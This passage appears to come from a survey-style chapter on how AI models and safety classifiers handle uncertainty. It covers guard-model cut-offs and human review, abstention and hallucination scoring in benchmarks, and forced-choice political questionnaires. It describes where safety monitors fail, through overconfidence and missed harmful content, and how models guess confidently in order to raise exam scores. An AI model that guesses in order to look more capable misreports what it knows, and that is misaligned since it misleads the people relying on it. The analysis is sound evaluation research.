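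The rewards may also be hard to learn from. An honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is divided. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 this is 1/256, while the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1 or −1, so noise could hide the useful signal. The proof's upper bound on the computing power Bob needs also grows about eightfold with every extra claim in a step. For ten claims the factor is around a billion, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that divide into a few parts at a time.

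## Safety classifiers that answer safe or unsafe

Once a model is in use, developers rely on safety classifiers, also called guard models, to decide what reaches its users. A classifier reads a user's message, the model's answer, or the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and labels it safe or unsafe. The system then usually blocks anything labeled unsafe. These forced verdicts are much faster than the debate verdicts used to train models.

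### From a score to a label

Many guard models are language models that answer a yes-or-no question such as "Is this message unsafe?" The model assigns a number to each possible next word, and software converts the numbers for "yes" and "no" into a probability. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a small guard model for text and images, uses this probability as a safety score and compares it with a cut-off to get the label.

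A developer who receives only the label can't set aside for human review the messages that barely crossed the cut-off, or use a stricter cut-off on a children's site.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a classifier makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it unflagged. When Hu swapped the letters, the more common error switched between flagging harmless items and missing harmful ones in four of 12 tests, so some of these verdicts depended on the order of the options.

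### Two cut-offs and a team of reviewers

Suppose a website receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier is calibrated and scores them as follows:

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,850 | 9 | 9,841 |

With one cut-off at 0.5, the site blocks 14 harmless messages and lets 24 harmful ones through, 38 errors in all. The usual summary is the F1 score, which is twice the number of harmful messages caught, divided by that same figure plus the number of errors. The site catches 76 harmful messages, so its F1 score is 152 / (152 + 38), or 80%.

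With two cut-offs, the site blocks messages scoring above 0.9, allows those below 0.1 and sends the 100 in between to human reviewers. This leaves 11 errors if the reviewers are always right, or 21 if they get one message in ten wrong.

The 100 reviews prevent at most 27 errors, so at least 73 of them only confirm the classifier's label. If the staff can read only 40 messages, the band has to narrow towards 0.5, where the label is most likely to be wrong. Widening the band soon becomes impractical, because the staff would have to read 9,850 more messages to find the last nine harmful ones, or about 1,100 for each.

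### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for an error that costs 1 and a refusal to decide that costs c. If a message has a probability p of being harmful, blocking it costs 1 − p on average, allowing it costs p, and sending it to a reviewer costs c. Review is the cheapest choice when

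c < p < 1 − c.

If a review is a fifth as bad as an error (c = 0.2), people should review every case scored between 0.2 and 0.8. If it is at least half as bad, they should review none. The same trade-off sets the confidence threshold for abstaining, where c = 0.2 corresponds to losing 4 points for a wrong answer and also gives a threshold of 80%.

The website's cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 are right when c = 0.1. Its total loss then falls from 38 to 21, with 11 from the remaining errors and 10 from the reviews.

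Missing a threat is usually worse than blocking a joke. If a missed harmful message costs M and a wrongly blocked one still costs 1, the band runs from c/M to 1 − c. With M = 10 and c = 0.2, reviewers should see every message scored between 0.02 and 0.8, which could be far more than they can handle. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a set limit.

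Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident, and the correction was to divide each score's log-odds by a constant, which ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With a constant of 9, a score of 98.9% becomes 62%, so at c = 0.2 the message goes to a reviewer instead of being blocked automatically. The correction doesn't change how messages rank by certainty, so a team that reads the 100 least certain messages each day would get the same 100 with or without it.

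The share of messages that are harmful matters even more. If a score of 0.9 is accurate on a benchmark where half the messages are harmful, a message with that score has 9 to 1 odds of being harmful. If only one message in 100 is harmful and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A developer who used the benchmark's cut-offs would block many harmless messages without review.

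### Handing doubtful cases to people

Two 2026 studies measured how much the error rate falls when a classifier refers the half of its decisions it is least confident in to people. Hu tested general-purpose models, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested ResponseGuard, a guard model for text and images.

| Classifier | Error on all items | Error on the more confident half |
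|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| ResponseGuard | 17.2% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 24.7% |

Confidence is therefore a useful guide for most of these models, but OLMo is wrong on about a quarter of the items it is most confident about. A large website also could not hand over half of all its messages for review. Live traffic should need less review than these tests because most of it is plainly harmless.

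Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to choose the cases for review more precisely. Their classifiers could answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Senior reviewers take the cases marked "inconclusive evidence", where the evidence is missing or unclear, and policy writers take those marked "inconclusive definition", where the policy has a gap. A second, simpler model then used these answers, the classifier's probabilities and its stated confidence to predict whether the label was wrong.

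When GPT-4o mini classified a set of English texts, the method sent 148 items to people, compared with 331 under the best simple confidence rule. The reported cost was $38, compared with $132 for that rule and $127 for trusting every label. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed, and for three of the nine classifiers the method was no cheaper than the best simple rule.

The $38 seems far too low. The test contained 150 errors, so $127 is about 85 cents per error. The paper sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews cost $80 before counting any errors that got through. Its formula subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch, even though the count of errors that got through already excludes them. If each error counts once, the total is about $123.

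The method is still much better than the simple rules at finding errors, since about two thirds of the items it sent to people had wrong labels. But when a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing an item lowers the total cost only if its label is wrong more than 64% of the time, so the possible savings were small.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba, adds a third label, "controversial", to safe and unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. In strict mode the system treats it as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

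Few training examples had the label "controversial", so the developers created more. They split their data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, one strict and one loose, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and the developers labelled an example "controversial" when the pair disagreed. The report contradicts itself about which mix makes a classifier strict. It says that extra safe examples made a model more permissive in an early experiment, but it also says that the strict classifier had extra safe examples. Finally, the developers used a larger model to help correct errors in the labels.

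To test the effect of the third label, the developers trained a 4-billion-parameter version with and without it. These are the F1 scores for classifying users' prompts:

| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
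| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Neither mode beats the two-label version on average. The gain comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark, which raises the average to 89.4. The headline results use the same selection. The 8-billion-parameter version averages 90.0 on English prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best competing model, but it would average about 86 in either mode alone.

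An operator who knows whether their own policy is strict or loose can make this choice in practice, so the gain is real. But the other classifiers were limited to one setting throughout. A two-label classifier that reports its score could also use a low cut-off on Aegis and a high one on ToxicChat, and the comparison doesn't show whether the third label would do better.

"Controversial" is also different from "unsure". A classifier can be certain that a request asks for a bloody fight scene and that policies differ on it, since a games studio would allow the scene and a primary school would not. It may be unsure about a message in unfamiliar slang that might be a threat or a joke, but the right label would be clear under any policy once someone explained the slang. A reviewer can resolve that doubt, but the operator has to decide whether to allow bloody fight scenes, and one decision covers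 all such requests.

The training method blurs this distinction. Two classifiers with different leanings will disagree both about content on which policies differ and about messages that are hard to interpret, and the method labels both "controversial".

A third label doesn't make the score reliable either. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3Guard was the best of 13 guard models at ranking unsafe content above safe content. But its calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for the paper's own model, and it made more errors with over 90% confidence. Some of this may reflect a difference in policy, because Qwen3Guard's F1 scores in the test closely match its strict mode, which would look overconfident on benchmarks with permissive labels.

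Developers can also merge the three labels back into two when they use them for training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training a small model with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for a controversial or unsafe one. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, so it behaved much like the models that learned to abstain on everything. After the developers added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and a different guard model still rated 98.1% of responses safe.

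### A middle level with the disputes removed

ReasoningShield checks the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can contain dangerous details even when the answer is harmless. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the classifier's middle level, "potentially harmful", by how much information the text reveals. A general remark that building a bomb involves preparing explosives is "potentially harmful", while step-by-step instructions are "harmful".

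The 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 93.0% for "safe", 82.4% for "potentially harmful" and 91.9% for "harmful". The middle level's lower score is unsurprising, because that level can be confused with either of the others. Suppose each level has 100 examples, and the classifier mislabels ten in each direction at each border. The outer levels then score 90% and the middle one 80%, even though both borders are equally hard. The results are close to this pattern, so they give little reason to think the middle level is especially vague.

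The test leaves out the most disputed examples. Three researchers labelled each example as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and Li and colleagues removed it if all three chose different labels. This is reasonable for calculating F1, which needs one correct label per example. They probably removed few examples, since agreement was fairly high (a kappa of 0.75).

But live traffic includes disputed messages, so the scores are probably somewhat higher than they would be in use. They also don't measure whether the classifier gives its middle label to text that people disagree about, even though Li and colleagues say they introduced that label partly to accommodate ambiguous cases. A simple test would be to run the classifier on the removed examples and count how often it chooses the middle label.

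For their main comparison with other guard models, they merged "potentially harmful" into "unsafe", because most of the others give only two labels.

### Good scores, poor answers

In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) examined the gap between scores and labels in models that read images. In one example, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains. One photo shows a rail yard from above, and the other is taken from the track. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B gave the rail yard an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the track 26.9%. The model correctly rated the track as the riskier scene but, with a cut-off of 50%, labelled both safe.

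Across 600 such pairs, this model scored the unsafe scene higher 88.0% of the time but labelled only 69.8% of individual scenes correctly. Some gap is normal, because picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one alone. In the standard signal-detection model, someone who judges 78% of single scenes correctly would pick the riskier of two 86% of the time.

Barrios and Barrios divide the 18-point gap into three parts. About 9 points come from a badly placed cut-off, and moving it could raise accuracy to 79.0%. Another 7 points come from overlap, since some safe scenes score higher than unsafe scenes from other pairs. The remaining 2 points come from ordering that holds only within a pair, which no shared cut-off can use.

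The researchers then sent two models the requests from 150 pairs as an ordinary user would, without mentioning safety. Three AI judges decided whether each answer warned of any risk.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly by score | Answers with a warning, unsafe scenes | Answers with a warning, safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.0% | 55% | 45% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 92.7% | 25% | 26% |

When asked directly, LFM2.5-VL-3B labelled the train track unsafe, but its ordinary answer explained shutter speeds and didn't mention the danger. A model that gives a poor label can still produce a useful score, but even a good score or label protects the user only if the developer builds a system that acts on it.

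The scores and the answers came from different prompts, and part of the difference between them may arise because only one prompt asked about safety. The models were also small, with at most 9.7 billion parameters. The benchmark's safe and unsafe photos came from different sources, so a rule based only on image size gets 82.3% of the labels right. The two models probably didn't rely on image size, since their rankings barely changed when the researchers made all the images the same size.

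Finding a better cut-off without labelled examples is difficult. Using a batch's average score as the cut-off worked well when half the scenes were unsafe, but by design it labels a large share of any batch safe. When every scene was unsafe, a combination of the two models with this cut-off missed about half of them on this benchmark. Setting the cut-off with labelled examples kept misses near 10% on all five benchmarks in that test, but the combined model then let through only 20% to 65% of the safe scenes.

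## Multiple-choice exams and the missing "I don't know"

A website can set a safety classifier's cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake is. Most exams for language models are scored without regard to this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", as right-or-wrong rewards in training do.

### Why guessing gets the higher score

Suppose two models take an exam of 100 questions with four options each. Both know 60 of the answers and know nothing about the other 40. The first answers "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about ten of them right and scores about 70. The second model scores higher unless all 40 guesses are wrong, which has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening. Even a model that knows only 48 answers would score about 61 by guessing the rest.

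A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the order. These are the average scores:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares a similar pair of models to explain why chatbots still invent facts. The errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to reply "I don't know" instead, but developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, and guessing raises those scores. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's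 birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The paper also surveys ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. They include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, as well as Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

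Kalai and colleagues kept their argument about scoring in the version of their paper that *Nature* published in May 2026. The argument is mainly about incentives, and OpenAI accepts in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Experiments on training rewards support one step of the argument, because models trained with right-or-wrong rewards almost stopped abstaining. It is harder to measure how strongly published benchmarks influence what developers reward.

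Right-or-wrong scoring is still a reasonable way to compare knowledge if every model guesses. A model that knows k of the 100 answers and guesses the rest scores k + (100 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 70 corresponds to 60 known answers. As in perception tests, forcing an answer keeps differences in caution out of the results. The comparison becomes unfair when only some models guess. The score also can't show whether a model can tell the 60 answers it knows from the 40 it guesses.

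### Putting a price on wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that every question should state how confident a model must be before answering. For a 75% threshold, for example, the instructions would state that a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams have used similar penalties, as did the American SAT in earlier years.

Researchers had already used penalties in specialised tests of hallucination, but mostly without stating them in the instructions to the model. Without that information, a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and which model scores highest may depend on the penalty chosen. The proposal would also add thresholds to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one extra test of honesty has little influence if all the others reward guessing. A tester could then ask the same questions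 at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

A threshold doesn't solve every problem with these exams. If a model knows only that a birthday is in autumn, the most useful reply is "sometime in autumn", but a list of four dates doesn't include that option.

One benchmark that does penalise errors is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Models write short answers instead of choosing from a list, and the score is

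100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

Abstentions and partly right answers count as zero, so answering improves the expected score when a model is more than 50% sure. The instructions tell models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, which is less precise than stating a threshold.

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that never answered would have come fourth. Scores have risen a lot since. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table shows approximate results for five models. Shares that Artificial Analysis didn't publish are calculated from its other figures.

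| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Claude would score higher if each wrong answer lost less than about half a point; above that, Gemini would. A single score therefore depends on a penalty that may not suit the reader. If the testers also publish the shares of right and wrong answers, readers can apply a different penalty.

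Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is even easier to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, so a model can reach 0% by never answering. In June 2026, the lowest rate the company listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Scoring of this kind seems to be spreading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality. Artificial Analysis's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey gives no credit to work that contains a serious hallucination. That penalises errors, but it isn't the same as giving credit for "I don't know". AA-Omniscience is a separate test, whereas the proposal was to change the scoring of exams that developers already use.

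### Three options that mean different things

A tester who wants to add an option to a multiple-choice exam has at least three to choose from.

| Added option | What it means | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The model can't answer | It is neither right nor wrong, so the tester has to decide what it earns |
| "None of the above" | Every listed answer is wrong | When the right answer is missing from the list |
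| "Cannot be determined" | The information given doesn't settle the question | When the question leaves out a necessary fact |

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A model that knows the capital is Canberra should choose "none of the above" with complete confidence, while a model that doesn't know should choose "I don't know".

"Cannot be determined" is often the correct answer in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which one is bad with computers. If the text doesn't settle it, a model that picks the old man is probably relying on a stereotype.

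Only "I don't know" is purely an abstention. The other two are answers that can be wrong, and choosing one correctly may take more knowledge than picking the most plausible option. Many experiments still count all three as abstentions, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### When an extra option attracts too many answers

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, took 500 questions from each of six sets and added "Unknown" to the options, which already included the right answer. Two of the sets, FLD and FOLIO, contain logic problems in which a model decides whether a conclusion is true or false given some premises. The other four are ordinary multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

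Three small commercial models chose "Unknown" very often on FLD and almost never on MMLU. The arrows show how their FLD results changed when that option became available.

| Model | Right on FLD | Wrong on FLD | "Unknown" on FLD | "Unknown" on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 21.6% → 4.6% | 42.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 38.1% → 7.4% | 69.4% | 2.4% |
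| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 23.5% → 7.3% | 38.6% | 1.8% |

The results changed little when the researchers labelled the true-or-false options A, B and C, as in an ordinary exam, or moved "Unknown" to another position. The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 percentage points.

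Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself can trigger abstention, and that models may be imitating abstention instead of expressing real doubt. The random words are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a model given the choices "true", "false" and "cerulean" can infer that the third is for everything else. One model explained that it was choosing the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The experiment shows that the option's wording hardly matters, but the models may still have had real doubts.

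"Unknown" also has a definite meaning in these logic problems: the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. It is the right answer to some problems in both datasets, although the researchers left those problems out of the main test. A model that looks for a proof, doesn't find one and picks "Unknown" may have made a logical mistake without intending to abstain. Two other results fit this explanation. Models chose "Unknown" more often when a proof needed more steps. When the researchers asked why, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these choices to the question being unanswerable, and the rest to their own limits.

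The researchers also repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option, and the models got about 66% right. Since half of all guesses would be right, models that knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. The score is also close to the 65% estimated for people in the dot-image experiment who would have said "not sure". It may overstate what the models knew when they abstained, because without "Unknown" the models could infer that the conclusion must be either true or false.

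A model with a 66% chance of being right should answer if a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstain if it loses 3. Ling and colleagues measured accuracy, which counts every "Unknown" as an error on these questions. On FLD, the "Unknown" option reduced DeepSeek's right answers by 25.4 per 100 questions and its wrong answers by 17.0, so it raises the score if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3, DeepSeek's score would rise from about 14 to 39.

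DeepSeek also used the "Unknown" option better than chance. Picking it at random just as often would have lost about 33 right answers and avoided only nine wrong ones. On a separate set of problems where "Unknown" was correct, the three models chose it 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 34.5% on problems with a true-or-false answer. The choice therefore contains information about doubt, but a model's abstention rate on one type of question is a very poor predictor of its rate on another.

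The strongest models may have less of this problem. In Google's small Gemma 4 models, the versions trained to follow instructions chose "Unknown" more often than those without that training. The gap largely closed in the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models.

### Answering when no option is right

GPT-5.4-nano got about 24% of the MMLU questions wrong before the option was added, so the models knowing the answers may not fully explain the low rates. Guessing was still the best strategy for accuracy. Removing the right answer is a clearer test of whether models can reject all the listed options.

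Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, leaving nine wrong options on each. Models could choose a wrong option or reply "ABSTAIN". A model might choose a wrong option because it never knew the answer, so the researchers focused on questions it had answered correctly in every run with all the options.

The last two columns show how often models still chose a wrong option on those questions under two sets of instructions. One set gave only the points at stake, and the other also told the model to abstain if no option was valid.

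| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Wrong option chosen, points only | Wrong option chosen, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 41.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |

With the extra instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it could reliably solve, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The problem may be worse outside mathematics. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini did so 42.2% of the time, though the two sets also offer different numbers of options.

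The size of the penalty had almost no effect. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% when a wrong answer lost half a point, 1 point and 2 points. But this was a weak test, because a right answer earned 4 points. Answering was therefore worthwhile above 33% confidence even with the largest penalty, and above 11% with the smallest. A penalty of 36 points, which sets the threshold at 90%, would be more informative.

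Kim and Jung also describe RiskEval, an earlier study that did use high penalties and found that models often kept answering when abstaining would have been better. Writing a threshold into an exam may therefore reveal that a model ignores it without making the model more careful. But experiments by He and colleagues showed that developers can train models to respond to a threshold in the prompt.

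Missing answers are harder to notice in a longer list. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) took five questions about the same passage and merged their 20 options into one list. The model had to match each question with an option, using each option at most once. The researchers then deleted two of the five right answers and let the model write "none" for any question whose answer was missing.

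They compared this with ordinary multiple-choice questions that included "none of these" as an option. A false answer means choosing one of the other options when the right answer is missing, and a false abstention means choosing "none of these" when the right answer is there.

| Model | False answers, merged list | False answers, printed option | False abstentions, merged list | False abstentions, printed option |
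|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

Printing the "none" option reduced false answers for all 11 models and increased false abstentions for 10 of them. A model's measured tendency to guess or abstain can therefore depend on where the test mentions "none".

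Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on every benchmark, but its rate with the merged list rose from 17% on these reading questions to 38% on GPQA and 54% on medical questions with images. The Qwen models gave false answers 90% to 100% of the time on every benchmark. All the models answered with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better in normal use.

Accuracy on the questions that still had a right answer does not show most of these differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 75.8% of them right and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 75.3%. But per 100 questions, including those with a missing answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose about nine wrong options and Flash-Lite chose about 40. Gemini 3.8 Flash also gave up some right answers, since it had matched 92% of the questions correctly when the list was complete and "none" was not allowed.

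Models may give false answers partly because they often work by elimination, and they can usually find a least bad option even when the right answer is missing. Merging the options from different questions into one list makes elimination harder, because an option that is clearly wrong for one question may be a plausible answer to another. When the list included every right answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 70% on ordinary multiple-choice questions to 47% with the merged list, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 96% to 92%. The length of the list didn't cause the drop, since models did at least as well as on the ordinary questions when the researchers replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones.

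### What a fair test has to measure

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) describes two tests of models that read images. The models had to choose the right description of a bird or dog. In the first test, the researchers added "none of the above" but kept the right description. In the second, they removed the right description, so "none of the above" became the correct answer. They ran both tests because a model could get a perfect score on the first without ever choosing "none of the above", and on the second by always choosing it.

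InternVL 2.5-8B, a small open model, made both kinds of mistake. Adding a "none of the above" option lowered its accuracy on birds from 61.4% to 55.7%. When the right description was missing and the options didn't name the species, it chose "none of the above" only 17.7% of the time. Another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did so 3.2% of the time. Both models could use the option when the answer was obvious, since they were almost perfect on an easier set of dog questions whose wrong options came from unrelated categories.

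A further experiment shows why "none of the above" shouldn't also have to mean "I can't tell". Atabuzzaman and colleagues blurred the images but left the right description on the list. InternVL chose "none of the above" 85% to 97% of the time, and Qwen 5% to 10%. They call InternVL's response appropriate, because a blurred image is a good reason to abstain. But one of the descriptions was right, so "none of the above" was false. Without that option, InternVL had picked the right description of a bird about 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the test should have offered "I can't tell" as a separate answer.

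A fair test would offer "I don't know" and "none of the above" separately and report at least four results:

1. The model's accuracy when it has to answer every question.
2. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same questions when it may abstain and knows the penalty for errors.
3. How often it still chooses an option after the tester removes the right answer from questions it can reliably solve.
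4. How often it recognises questions that the information given can't settle.

The first two results show how many right answers the model gives up for each error it avoids. Repeating the second measurement with several penalties, including high ones, would show whether the model adjusts its answers to the threshold. Repeating it with the "I don't know" option worded differently, or mentioned only in the instructions, would show how much the model's abstentions depend on the format.

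The mix of cases matters here, as it does with safety classifiers. If "Unknown" were the correct answer to half the problems in a test, a model answering at the rates in the logic experiment would be right about 71% of the times it chose "Unknown". If it were correct for one problem in ten, that figure would fall to about 22%. Testers should therefore report the mix and, if possible, match it to the questions users ask.

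Removing right answers is easy because existing exams already identify them, but the remaining options must all be wrong. Otherwise, a test can mark a model wrong for choosing a valid answer. Eltahir and colleagues used three AI models to check their merged lists for other valid options, and at least two of the models flagged one in 7.5% of the reading questions. Kim and Jung filtered out mathematics questions where another option could also count as correct.

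## Questionnaires that make a model pick a side

Opinion questionnaires are multiple-choice tests with no correct answers. Researchers give them to language models to see which values they express, because a chatbot with a political leaning could influence millions of users. The Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire, includes the proposition "the freer the market, the freer the people". The options are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". Researchers can't score the test if a model replies that it has no opinion, so many researchers add an instruction that the model must choose one of the options.

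The forced pick may reveal an attitude or create one. Without an answer key, a researcher can only compare the pick with other evidence, such as the model's answer to a reworded question or its choices in a realistic task.

### Answers that change with the wording

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. One of the ten described this as giving the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases".

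Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction and gave the 62 propositions to ten models that are long out of date. Both versions of GPT-4, one version of GPT-3.5 and a small model called Zephyr never picked an option. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions.

The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model said it could not hold an opinion, but only six were refusals to answer. Another 63 presented arguments for both sides, and 22 presented arguments for one side. A "no opinion" option would have made these answers easy to count, but it would have misdescribed the 22 that argued for one side.

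Stronger instructions worked better on some models than on others. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time under every instruction, while GPT-4 almost never did. Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats.

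Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its score went from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social scale. Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording, so the direction of their leaning varied much less than its size.

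Finally, the researchers asked these two models for free text, such as a blog post about the proposition. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. None changed in the opposite direction, which suggests the format affected how readily the models agreed with anything. That could also explain why the free-text answers looked more right-wing and libertarian, since disagreeing with a left-wing statement counts as a move to the right. The economic shift is weak evidence in any case, because the reported percentages are consistent with only four of six changes in that direction for GPT-3.5 and seven of ten for Mistral.

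The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the comparison shows what happens when the answer options are removed, but not what the models would have written if they had been allowed to stay neutral.

### Newer models usually comply

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of its 225 short scenarios offers two reasonable courses of action that reflect opposite values, such as obedience and personal freedom. Of 148,500 replies in English, only 51 were explicit refusals, and 1.8% were unusable for any reason.

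This doesn't show that models have become more willing to state political opinions, because choosing what someone in a story should do is a milder request. Many recent models still avoid taking sides when they can, as the high rates of neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* showed.

The problem is harder to notice when a model follows the instruction to choose. When GPT-4 didn't follow it, researchers could at least see that the format didn't work for it. A model that always picks an option produces a complete set of answers, even if it wouldn't have taken a side without the instruction.

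### The case for fixed answers

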